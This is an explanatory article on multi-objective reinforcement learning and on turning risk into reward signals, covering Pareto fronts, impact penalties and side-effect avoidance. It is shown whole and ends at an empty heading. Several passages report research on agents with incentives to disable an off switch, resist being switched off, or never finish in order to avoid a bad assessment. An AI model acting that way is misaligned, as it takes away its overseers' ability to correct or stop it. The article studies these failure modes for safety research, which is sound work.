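# Multi-objective reinforcement learning and the minimisation of risk in agent behaviour

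## Rewards, policies and the Pareto front

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, meaning a program that takes actions, learns from several reward signals at once. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a single number after each action and learns to maximise the total. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, it receives a separate number for each thing its designers care about, and the learning algorithm keeps these numbers apart. One number might measure how well a robot does its job, and another how much damage it does along the way. The designers can then see how much performance they would lose for a given gain in safety, and decide whether to accept the loss.

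### Learning from one reward

The usual model of the single-reward problem is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a *state*, a description of its situation, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a numerical *reward*. McGill University's *Lecture 5* (2026) uses chess and dialogue as examples. In chess the state is the board position and an action is a legal move. The reward comes only at the end of the game and is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In a dialogue the state is everything the speakers have said so far, and an action is the next word or sentence.

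The agent's aim is a high *return*, the total reward over a run. A task with no natural end could pile up an infinite total, so researchers usually shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts in full if it arrives on the next step and as 8.1 if it arrives two steps after that. For tasks that stop after a fixed number of steps, the rewards can be summed without discounting.

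A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It can be deterministic, always choosing the same action in a given state, or stochastic, choosing at random according to probabilities set for that state. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return if the agent starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. The *Q-value* is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on.

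$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

Here $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that step. The formula adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, and averages this sum over the possible next states. Many learning algorithms estimate the Q-values of the best policy from experience and then take the action with the highest Q-value.

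Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, recall a theorem about finite problems with one reward and a discounted sum as the return. In these problems, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is at least as good as every other policy, so the agent does not need to choose actions at random or remember the rewards it has already collected. When the reward is a vector, the agent may need to do both.

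### Several rewards at once

A *multi-objective Markov decision process* (MOMDP) differs from the ordinary kind in one component. Its reward function produces a vector of $n$ numbers, one per *objective*. The value of a policy is then a vector too:

$$\mathbf{V}^\pi = E\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_{k+1} \;\Big|\; \pi\Big]$$

Q-values become vectors in the same way. Quantities the agent should keep low, such as damage or fuel use, have a minus sign so that higher values are better in every component.

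Keeping the objectives separate makes the agent's choices easier to question. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2022) imagines a household robot that has smashed a vase and whose owner asks why it did not swerve. A robot with one all-purpose reward can answer only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. A robot with separate objectives can answer that swerving would have almost eliminated the chance of breaking the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. Perhaps the robot misjudged where the dog was. Or perhaps its estimate was right, but the owner would have accepted the extra risk to the dog, and the designers weighed the two outcomes wrongly. These errors need different fixes, and the single score doesn't show which one occurred.

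With more than one objective, policies cannot always be ranked from worst to best, because each of two policies may be better than the other on a different objective. They can still be compared by a weaker standard called *Pareto dominance*. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one.

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \iff \forall i:\, V_i^{\pi} \ge V_i^{\pi'} \;\text{ and }\; \exists i:\, V_i^{\pi} > V_i^{\pi'}$$

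Nobody who cares about these objectives, and only these, has a reason to choose a dominated policy. Strike all of those out and what is left is the *Pareto front*:

$$PF(\Pi) = \{\pi \in \Pi : \text{no } \pi' \in \Pi \text{ has } \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi}\}$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies open to the agent. The same name serves for the outcomes of those policies, which one can plot as points on a chart.

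### A delivery robot with three routes

Suppose a robot carries a parcel across a building. Its *primary objective*, which measures how well it does the task, gives it 30 points for the delivery and deducts 1 point per step. Its *risk objective* gives it a reward of −1 if it breaks something on the way and 0 if it does not. A breakage does not stop the delivery, no run has more than one, and there is no discounting, so the expected return on the risk objective is minus the probability of a breakage. The robot can take a short route past shelves of glassware or a long one that avoids them.

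| Route | Steps | Task return | Chance of breakage | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 20 | 10% | (20, −0.10) |
| Middle | 16 | 14 | 5% | (14, −0.05) |
| Long | 20 | 10 | 0% | (10, 0) |

No route dominates another, because the routes that score higher are also more likely to end in a breakage. The short route scores 6 points more than the middle route, but its risk of breakage is 10% rather than 5%. The middle route scores 4 points more than the long route, but the long route has no risk of breakage. If the robot must always take the same route, all three are on the Pareto front.

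The robot could also toss a fair coin before each delivery, taking the short route on heads and the long one on tails. Its average task return would be $0.5 \times 20 + 0.5 \times 10 = 15$, and its chance of breakage would be $0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 0\% = 5\%$. The middle route has the same chance of breakage but returns only 14 points, so the coin toss dominates it. More generally, if the robot takes the short route with probability $p$, it averages $10 + 10p$ points at a breakage rate of $10p$ percent, and any $p$ from 0.4 to 0.5 dominates the middle route. At $p = 0.4$, the robot matches the middle route's 14 points with only a 4% chance of breakage.

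On a chart of task return against breakage, randomising between the short and long routes gives average results on the straight line between them. The middle route lies just under that line, so it is on the Pareto front only if the robot may not randomise. Its position under the line also means that no weighted sum of the two objectives ranks it first.

A *mixture policy* picks one of several deterministic policies at random. Roijers and colleagues show that the robot's case is general, at least for discounted problems that never end: once mixtures are available, no policy can dominate the best of them. They also adapt an example from White (1982) in which the agent uses memory instead of chance. The agent has one state and three actions, worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) per step. No other fixed choice dominates always taking the third action. But an agent that alternates between the first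 two averages about 1.5 per step on each objective, and its policy dominates always taking the third whenever the discount factor is above 0.5. The delivery robot could likewise take the short route one day and the long one the next. It would need to remember what it did the day before, which an agent with a single reward never has to do.

Users may have reason to reject the coin toss. Hayes and colleagues expect that patients would object to a policy that chose between medicines at random, however good its averages. A less obvious problem is that a user may not experience the average. If a customer needs the parcel within 18 steps, the middle route always arrives in time, while the coin toss misses the deadline on half of all deliveries despite averaging 15 points. If the long-run average matters, one should average the returns first and then judge the result, a criterion called *scalarised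 expected returns* (SER). If each run matters by itself, as with a patient who goes through a treatment once, one should judge each run and then average the judgements, a criterion called *expected scalarised returns* (ESR). The coin toss is sure to beat the middle route only under SER.

### One policy or a set to choose from

The Pareto front narrows the choice without making it. To pick a single policy, someone has to say how much of one objective is worth how much of another. A *utility function* is that statement in mathematical form, a function $u$ that turns the vector of returns into one number:

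$$V_u^\pi = u(\mathbf{V}^\pi), \qquad u: \mathbb{R}^n \to \mathbb{R}$$

This is the SER version, since $u$ acts on averages. An owner who counts a breakage as a loss of 50 points values the short route at $20 - 0.10 \times 50 = 15$, the middle at 11.5 and the long at 10, and so sends the robot by the short route, past the glassware. At 150 points per breakage, the values are 5, 6.5 and 10, and the owner chooses the long route. Researchers usually require only that $u$ be monotonically increasing, meaning that utility must rise if a policy improves on one objective and gets no worse on the others. A dominated policy can then never have the highest utility, so it is enough to search the Pareto front.

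If the designers know $u$ in advance and do not expect it to change, the agent can learn the one policy that is best for it, which is called *single-policy* learning. If $u$ is a weighted sum, this reduces to the ordinary problem, because the weighted rewards still add up step by step. Other functions make it harder. Roijers and colleagues give a small example in which utility is the smaller of two totals. The agent reaches a state where one action gives rewards of (4, 4) and the other gives (0, 5). If it has already collected (3, 3), the first action is better, since it ends with (7, 7) and a utility of 7 instead of 3. If it has collected (5, 0), the second is better, since it ends with (5, 5) and a utility of 5 instead of 4. The best action depends on past rewards as well as the current state, so an algorithm that stores one best action per state will choose wrongly in one of the two cases.

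The alternative is *multi-policy* learning, in which the agent learns a set of policies covering the worthwhile trade-offs and someone picks from the set later. Roijers and colleagues describe two situations that call for it. In the first, the weights become known only after the agent has learned. For example, a public transport operator trades commuters' time against pollution and must buy pollution credits at a price that changes daily. Replanning the whole network every morning may be infeasible, but looking up the best plan for that day's price in a ready-made set is easy. In the second, which they call decision support, nobody can write down the utility function. A new train line might speed up the system but spoil a view, or the members of a committee might disagree about a decision they have to make. People then find it much easier to choose among real alternatives than to put weights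 on hypothetical ones. The delivery robot's owner may not know whether a breakage is "worth" 50 points or 150, but still see immediately which of the three rows in the table looks right.

Hayes and colleagues criticise the common practice of tuning a single reward by hand. Engineers typically write a reward, train the agent, then adjust the numbers and retrain until the behaviour is acceptable. This covers only the trade-offs they happen to try, so they may miss a much better one. It also leaves engineers to make decisions that belong to others, such as a government when the agent runs a reservoir and has to weigh irrigation against floods. If users change their minds, the agent has to be retrained, whereas an agent with a set of policies could switch to another one. Hayes and colleagues support their case with two studies of a controller for a wet clutch, a part that has to engage both quickly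 and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions and found some better policies. This is only one modest control task, but it shows that engineers can settle for an acceptable policy when a better one exists. Hayes and colleagues add that learning the whole set of policies may even take less computation than the repeated hand-tuning it replaces. They acknowledge that published papers typically leave out those rounds of tuning, so the saving is hard to check.

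### Where the field came from, and the case for alignment

Decision theorists worked on ordered lists of criteria as early as the 1960s. *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) was an early step in applying this work to learning agents. Its running example is a hungry ass standing halfway between two plates of food. If the ass walks to one plate, a thief may empty the other, so the greedy animal guards both and starves. The compromise the paper proposes is to lose as few plates as possible while eating enough to stay alive. This rule requires food eaten and plates stolen to be measured separately, so the paper makes the reward a vector and compares policies by a fixed ordering of its components. It also gives conditions under which some optimal policy depends only on the current state.

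The 2014 survey by Roijers and colleagues sorted the literature by three questions: whether the user needs one policy or several, whether the utility function is a weighted sum or merely increasing, and whether the agent may act at random. They were surprised to find that the full Pareto front is necessary only when the user needs several policies, the utility function may not be a weighted sum, and the agent may not act at random. In every other case a smaller set is enough. The 2022 guide by Hayes and colleagues turned this approach into a procedure for practitioners, which begins with whatever they can find out about the user's utility.

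*Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues, 2018) links multi-objective reinforcement learning to AI safety. Alignment here means getting an AI system to behave as people want and in ways that stay beneficial to them. Vamplew and colleagues observe that the various ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks proposed for constraining such systems require an agent to consider several factors that may conflict. If so, an agent that follows one of these frameworks is solving a multi-objective problem, whether or not its designers describe it that way. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) return to the argument in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, writing that a separate objective for each aspect of alignment may help to produce behaviour that is difficult or impossible to get from a single reward.

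A utility function eventually reduces the reward vector to one number, so a sceptic can ask why the designers do not simply give the agent that number from the start. *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, by Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues, accepts that the user ultimately gets a single quantity from a policy, but argues that it may be impossible, infeasible or undesirable to write that quantity as one reward when the agent has to learn. This seems right for the delivery robot, whose owner can choose a route from the table but could not have said beforehand how much weight to give broken glass. The argument is weaker where that weight is known and stable. In either case, the 2018 argument presupposes that someone can write a usable reward signal for each factor, including harm. If the robot's risk objective counts only broken vases, the robot learns nothing from it about avoiding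 harm to the dog.

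## Turning risk into a reward signal

To build a risk objective, designers have to decide what to measure and how much to penalise the agent at each step. They can measure the probability of failure, the severity of damage, the amount of change in the environment, or the effect on other people. Each choice requires them to know something different in advance, such as which states are dangerous or what the next person to use the environment will want.

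### The probability of failure

The simplest risk signal marks some states as failures and charges the agent for reaching one. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, call these *error states*. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure gets too high. An error state ends the run, and the risk of a policy $\pi$ from state $x$ is the probability of ever reaching one:

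$$\rho^\pi(x) = P(\text{some } x_i \text{ is an error state} \mid x_0 = x)$$

A learning algorithm needs a number at every step, though, and this is one probability for the whole run. Geibel and Wysotzki solve the problem with a cost $\bar r$ that is 1 when the agent enters an error state and 0 otherwise. (Formally, the charge falls on the step from the error state into an added final state, so that the formula also holds for runs that begin in an error state.) Without discounting, the total cost of a run is 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not, and the average of such totals is the share of runs that fail:

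$$\rho^\pi(x) = E\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \bar r_i \;\Big|\; x_0 = x\Big]$$

If 3 runs in 100 fail, the average total cost is 0.03. An algorithm that estimates expected returns can therefore estimate the probability of failure. The delivery robot's reward of −1 for a breakage is this cost with its sign reversed.

Designers could instead include a large negative reward for explosions in the task reward. Geibel and Wysotzki object that the agent's score would not show how likely an explosion is, so designers could not keep that probability below a set limit. They also think that when lives are at stake, the harm from an explosion should not be combined with the plant's yield.

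They look for the policy with the highest value $V$ whose risk stays at or below a limit $\omega$. To find it, they weigh value against risk:

$$V_\xi^\pi(x) = \xi V^\pi(x) - \rho^\pi(x)$$

The algorithm starts at $\xi = 0$, where only risk counts, and learns a policy with the lowest risk it can find. If this policy exceeds the risk limit $\omega$, the limit is probably too strict. Otherwise the algorithm raises $\xi$ in small steps, relearning each time, until the risk exceeds $\omega$. Geibel and Wysotzki first tried this on a 6×6 grid with error states along two edges, where 21% of moves went in a wrong direction and the limit was 13%. The minimum-risk policy kept every non-error square under the limit and had an average value of 0.442. The policy that ignored risk reached 0.46 but left two squares over the limit. The algorithm stopped at $\xi = 0.64$, with a policy between these two.

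Their main experiment uses a tank that feeds a distillation column. The column works best if the outflow stays near 0.8, but the inflow varies at random, and the tank level has to stay between 0.25 and 0.75 for 16 steps. The task reward is minus the squared distance of the outflow from 0.8, and a level outside the range is an error state. Li and colleagues had already solved this problem in 2002 with a mostly analytical method that fixes the schedule of outflows in advance. The table compares total squared distances, where lower is better.

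| Allowed chance of leaving the range | Schedule of Li and colleagues | Learned schedule | Learned controller that reads the tank level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0123 | 0.0104 | 0.0076 |
| 10% | 0.0484 | 0.0622 | 0.0200 |

The controller that reads the tank level does best, but a fixed schedule cannot use that information. The learned schedule does better than the other fixed schedule at the looser limit and worse at the stricter one. The stronger argument for learning is that it can be applied to more kinds of problem. Li and colleagues assumed normally distributed inflows and a linear system, while Geibel and Wysotzki also tested their algorithm on a nonlinear version in which the concentrations of two substances had to stay in range as well. The algorithm found a wide range of trade-offs in that version but could not bring the risk below 6.2%.

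The total cost equals the probability of failure only without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that is certain to fail at step 100 has a discounted risk of $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. A policy with a 40% chance of failing immediately has a discounted risk of 0.40, so it looks worse, even if it never fails in the other 60% of runs. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first policy's discounted risk would be about 0.00003.

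Geibel and Wysotzki still see a use for discounted risk. Their algorithm may switch back and forth between policies if it discounts the reward but not the cost. It is sure to converge in a finite problem if it uses the same discount factor for both and keeps $\xi$ fixed. They suggest keeping two estimates, so that the agent learns from the discounted risk while the algorithm checks the true risk against the limit. In the grid world, this led to the same policy as before. If every step carries a 1% chance that the run stops, discounted risk is the probability of failing before it does. This measure may suit a task with no natural end, but it is a poor guide for a plant that must never explode.

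An agent that learns this signal from experience has to fail in order to learn, so it should be trained in a simulator. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out that an agent using Geibel's method must repeatedly visit error states, such as car collisions, helicopter crashes and bankruptcies.

### The cost of damage

An error-state signal gives every failure the same penalty and counts only the first. If failures differ in severity, designers can set a separate penalty for each kind. Suppose the delivery robot loses 5 points for breaking a mug and 200 for breaking a vase, and carries on after either. Its expected undiscounted return on the risk objective is then minus the expected total penalty for breakages. A certain loss of 2 points and a 1% chance of losing 200 have the same expected penalty, so designers who are more concerned about the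 rare large loss need another measure, such as the variance of the return or its average over the worst runs.

Someone still has to set the penalties, and designers may not have thought of every kind of damage an agent can do. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that has to push a box across a room quickly. Its designers overlooked the rug, so the robot dirties it by pushing the box over it. The paper proposes that the agent learn a second reward function, for side effects, after deployment. The agent learns from people who approve its actions, correct them or demonstrate better ones, or it explores by itself. It then fits a model that predicts the penalty in situations it has not met, and plans again.

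Saisubramanian and colleagues keep this penalty separate from the task reward partly because the two may have different units, such as the time taken to push a box and the cost of cleaning a rug. The penalty also depends on the user, who may prefer some dirt to a robot that takes ten times as long. They limit the method to harm that is not catastrophic and appears immediately after the action, which is sensible because the agent learns about damage only after somebody has noticed it. The learned penalty may be wrong where feedback was scarce or biased, as may the cost models that developers train for language models.

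### Change to the environment

Some researchers have tried to do without a list of possible damage by penalising change in general. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain the reasoning: people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes roughly approximates what they want. The agent receives

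$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $s'$ is the *baseline*, the state the world would have been in by default, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. A multi-objective agent would receive $-d$ as a separate reward.

The deviation $d$ should not depend on trivial differences, such as where the robot happens to be standing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore look at what the agent can still bring about. The reachability $R(x; y)$ is 1 if the agent can certainly get from state $x$ to state $y$ and 0 if it cannot. (In a discounted version, it also falls with the number of steps.) *Relative reachability* is the average loss over all states $s$ in the set of states $S$:

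$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

A robot can stand on any of 10 squares in a room with two vases. Each vase is whole or broken, so there are 40 states, and the robot can reach all of them while both vases are whole. If it breaks one, it can never again reach the 20 states in which that vase is whole, and the relative reachability penalty is 20/40 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach 30 states and the penalty is 0.75. A cruder measure, based only on whether the robot can return to the baseline state, gives a penalty of 1 in both cases, so after breaking one vase the robot would have no reason to spare the other. Relative reachability still penalises breaking the second vase, though only half as much as the first.

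Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with achievable rewards. In their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which may have nothing to do with the task. The agent learns Q-values for each one and compares every action $a$ with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

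$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

The agent then receives its task reward $r$ minus a rescaled version of this penalty:

$$r_{\text{AUP}} = r(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

The denominator, called the scale, makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. A robot that breaks a machine can no longer do well on any goal that involves the machine. If the robot stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals, it will probably also stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has written it down. In experiments by Turner and colleagues, as few as five randomly generated reward functions were enough to make the agent cautious.

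AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. For example, an agent that is about to be switched off can score higher on almost every auxiliary reward if it disables the switch. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still presents the method with the same absolute differences.

### How impact penalties misfire

Much depends on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues and Turner and colleagues compare three, each of which can lead the agent astray.

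| Baseline | What the agent's world is compared with | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the run began | Preventing changes made by others |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had done nothing all along | Undoing the task |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Leaving delayed harm in place |

In one of the grid worlds that Krakovna and colleagues built in 2018, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating is irreversible, so when the starting state is the baseline, the customer's meal counts as a departure from it. Agents with a relative-reachability or attainable-utility penalty and this baseline took the dish off the belt. Either inaction baseline removes this incentive, since the customer would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

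Another belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks under the inaction baseline, so the agent receives a penalty for as long as the vase stays whole. Most versions of the penalty led the agent to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Versions that penalised only irreversible losses did not, because lifting a vase off a belt is reversible. Stepwise inaction also avoids the problem, by penalising each action only once, when the agent takes it.

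This creates a difficulty with delayed harm. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, a broken vase is the default outcome. Researchers therefore project forward from both acting and doing nothing, assuming the agent does nothing afterwards, and compare the results. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, show that this is not enough. In their example, an agent goes out to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door is left open. The method penalises the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so the agent has no reason to close it, though it would have one under the inaction baseline.

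The agent should therefore close the door it opened, but it should not break the vase it rescued. Lindner and colleagues attribute the difference to the task, since the open door is only a means of getting to the shop, while the whole vase is the purpose of the rescue. Neither inaction baseline distinguishes the two cases. To address this, the 2020 paper keeps the inaction baseline and rewards the agent in every state where the task is complete. Lindner and colleagues reply that many tasks have no such state, and that an agent that keeps collecting rewards has a reason to resist being switched off. In Federation University's *Improving the safety of advanced AI systems*, Peter Vamplew says he wants a vacuuming robot that may move a chair to clean under it but then puts the chair back. He and his colleagues published a potential-based impact signal for low-impact agents in 2021.

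An agent may also do nothing. In the grid worlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal ends the run, after which the agent can earn no auxiliary reward. The penalty for finishing therefore equals the whole scale, and the reward for finishing is $1 - \lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent never finishes. Designers might start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent becomes useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the next reduction may take it straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. The problem is worst where small disturbances grow, as in the weather, because every action then leads to a very different world. Inaction is not always safe either. Krakovna and colleagues note that if a car would crash at the next bend by default, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

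Even with a good baseline, the amount of change may be a poor guide to harm. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for each kilogram of waste. The controller would choose a reaction that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Raising $\lambda$ eventually shuts the plant down, while the poison is still released if $\lambda$ is lowered. The same penalty would discourage the controller from capturing carbon dioxide, even at no cost.

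The experiments show that better design choices help. Full AUP, with stepwise inaction and absolute differences, passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests, while relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed the off-switch and conveyor-belt tests. But full AUP had a perfect model of its small world and planned nine steps ahead, and a version without a model failed the off-switch test. Approximation also makes these methods less reliable. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method rewards an agent for staying able to do future tasks that would have been possible by default. With exact calculation, the agent avoided every side effect in the worlds where that calculation was feasible. With a neural network approximation, it averaged 1.04 side effects per run in a puzzle with three boxes, compared with 3 for an agent without the reward.

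### The interests of other people

Relative reachability and AUP measure what the agent itself can still do. A tall robot that leaves the salt on a high shelf loses nothing by this measure, even if the next cook cannot reach it. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, base the signal on other people's prospects instead. The agent acts first and the others act after it has finished, so the extra reward arrives on the last step:

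$$r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not final} \\ \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\, V(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is final} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward and each $V$ is a possible value function for someone who comes later, with probability $P(V)$. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, called caring coefficients, determine where the agent falls between selfish ($\alpha_2 = 0$) and selfless ($\alpha_1 = 0$). Designers who fear a rare bad outcome can replace the average with the lowest $V(s')$. To prevent harm without rewarding the agent for being helpful, they can replace $V(s')$ with the smaller of $V(s')$ and $V(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state.

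In a related version, the agent earns a bonus if a later user can still begin some activity, such as making a salad. Without discounting, if the agent loses 1 point per step and the bonus is 5 points, it will take up to five extra steps to keep that activity possible.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the approach in a simulated kitchen. An agent that ignored others left the fridge open, and the food spoiled. Their agent, which considered the next cook's abilities, avoided this. So did a comparison agent that judged future tasks by its own abilities, because the next cook had the same ones. When the abilities differed, considering the next cook's was sometimes more effective. In these tests the next cook's value function was known for certain, but a designer will rarely have that knowledge.

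The signal has loopholes. An agent that expects a bad final assessment could avoid it by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that an optimal agent will finish if there is no discounting, every step carries a penalty, and some policy is sure to finish. In a preprint of the same work, they concede that an agent may do harm and then just enough good to offset it, even under the version meant to prevent harm. Designers can reward the agent according to how the worst-off person fares, but they still have to decide whose interests count. One example in the paper is a deer that would like to eat the vegetables in a garden.

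### When the risk signal is wrong

Designers use a risk objective partly because they cannot write a perfect task reward, but they may do no better with the risk signal. A list of error states can be incomplete, a penalty can be too small, and a value function can misrepresent what others want. Lindner and colleagues make this criticism of AUP in particular. Its auxiliary rewards could express which changes are harmful, but they would have to do so correctly in every state, so designers would again need to write a perfect reward. Turner and colleagues succeeded with random auxiliary rewards, but this only partly answers the criticism because their grid worlds contained little that the agent could damage.

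Vamplew, Cameron Foale and Richard Dazeley propose having several people write the reward separately. Their plan, posted on the research funding site Manifund as *Mitigating Reward Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning Using Multiple Independent Reward Specifications*, borrows from NASA software engineers, who in the late 1980s used independent specifications and implementations of the same program. If mistakes are independent, comparing the results should expose them. Each designer would write one reward function from a description of the task. The agent would receive the rewards as a vector and combine them with a utility function such as *maximin*, which ranks a policy by its lowest score.

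Suppose Ana's reward penalises only broken glass and Ben's penalises only harm to the dog. Ana's reward scores the route past the glass 2 out of 10 and the route past the dog 9. Ben's scores them 9 and 2. Both score a long route that avoids both hazards 7. The routes' lowest scores are 2, 2 and 7, so under maximin the robot takes the long route, although neither designer thought of both hazards.

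The choice of utility function matters a great deal. Maximin lets any single designer block a policy, even if that designer's reward is mistaken, and if the designers use different scales, the one with the largest penalties may decide the outcome. The median protects against a single mistaken designer, but it would also ignore Ben if he were the only one of five designers to remember the dog. Vamplew and colleagues plan to compare utility functions, beginning with rewards that practitioners wrote for a 2023 study by Booth and colleagues. They would use tasks with a known true reward, hide it from the agents, and compare the multi-objective agent with agents trained on each designer's reward alone. They also want to collect rewards from about 100 people for a harder task and to try rewards written by language models.

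The proposal contains a plan but no results. Vamplew and colleagues say it could fail if the designers' mistakes are correlated or if no utility function works well. They consider both very unlikely, and cite Booth and colleagues' analysis on the first. For risk signals, correlated mistakes seem a more serious worry than they allow. People who read the same description of a task may well overlook the same hazard, and no utility function can account for a hazard that none of them included.

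## Weighted sums and the scalar reward dispute

The easiest way to combine a task reward with a risk signal is to give each a weight and add them. This is *linear scalarisation*. AUP is an example, since the agent receives its task reward minus a weighted penalty. With weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the utility of a policy is

$$u(\mathbf{V}^\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i V_i^\pi = E\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_{i,k+1} \;\Big|\; \pi\Big]$$

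where $r_{i,k+1}$ is the reward on objective $i$ at step $k+1$. The two expressions are equal because a weighted sum of averages is the average of the weighted sums. Designers can therefore apply the weights at every step and give the agent the result as its only reward. The agent then has an ordinary Markov decision process to solve, and any standard algorithm will do. SER and ESR also give the same answer.

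This convenience has made weighted sums the default. In their post *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley call them the most widely adopted way of handling several objectives in single-reward research. Many grid worlds, for example, subtract 1 point per step and apply a separate penalty for hitting a wall or stepping in a puddle. Work on language models still uses weighted sums. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains agents that search for information to answer questions, and rewards them for answer quality plus 0.25 times their progress in retrieving the right material.

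### The route that no weight selects

Suppose the delivery robot's owner deducts $\lambda$ points for each percentage point of breakage risk:

$$u = \text{task return} - \lambda \times \text{chance of breakage in per cent}$$

A loss of 50 points per breakage corresponds to $\lambda = 0.5$, and a loss of 150 points to $\lambda = 1.5$.

| $\lambda$ | Short route (20 points, 10%) | Middle route (14 points, 5%) | Long route (10 points, 0%) |
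|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **15** | 11.5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | **11** | 9.5 | 10 |
| 1.0 | **10** | 9 | **10** |
| 1.1 | 9 | 8.5 | **10** |
| 1.5 | 5 | 6.5 | **10** |

The short route scores highest when $\lambda$ is below 1, and the long route does when $\lambda$ is above 1. The middle route, which has a 5% risk, never scores highest, because it beats the long route only when $\lambda$ is below 0.8 and the short route only when $\lambda$ is above 1.2. If the owner raises $\lambda$ from 0.99 to 1.01, the robot's risk drops from 10% to 0%.

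The same thing happens whenever a mixture of two policies $A$ and $B$ dominates a third policy $M$. If the mixture uses $A$ with probability $p$ and all weights are positive, then

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^M < p\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^A + (1-p)\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^B \le \max\big(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^A,\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^B\big)$$

so either $A$ or $B$ scores higher than $M$. On a chart, policies like $M$ lie in a dent, or *concave* part, of the Pareto front. Peter Vamplew and others drew attention to this limit for reinforcement learning in 2008. It matters when the policy in the dent is the one the user wants, as with the customer who needs the parcel within 18 steps.

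Letting the robot randomise removes the dent but doesn't give the owner much more control. At $\lambda = 1$, every mixture of the short and long routes scores exactly 10, so the agent has no reason to prefer a 4% risk to a 9% one. At any other $\lambda$, it goes back to one of the two extremes. (In a problem with a limit on risk, $\lambda$ has another role, as the price of that limit.)

### Setting the weights

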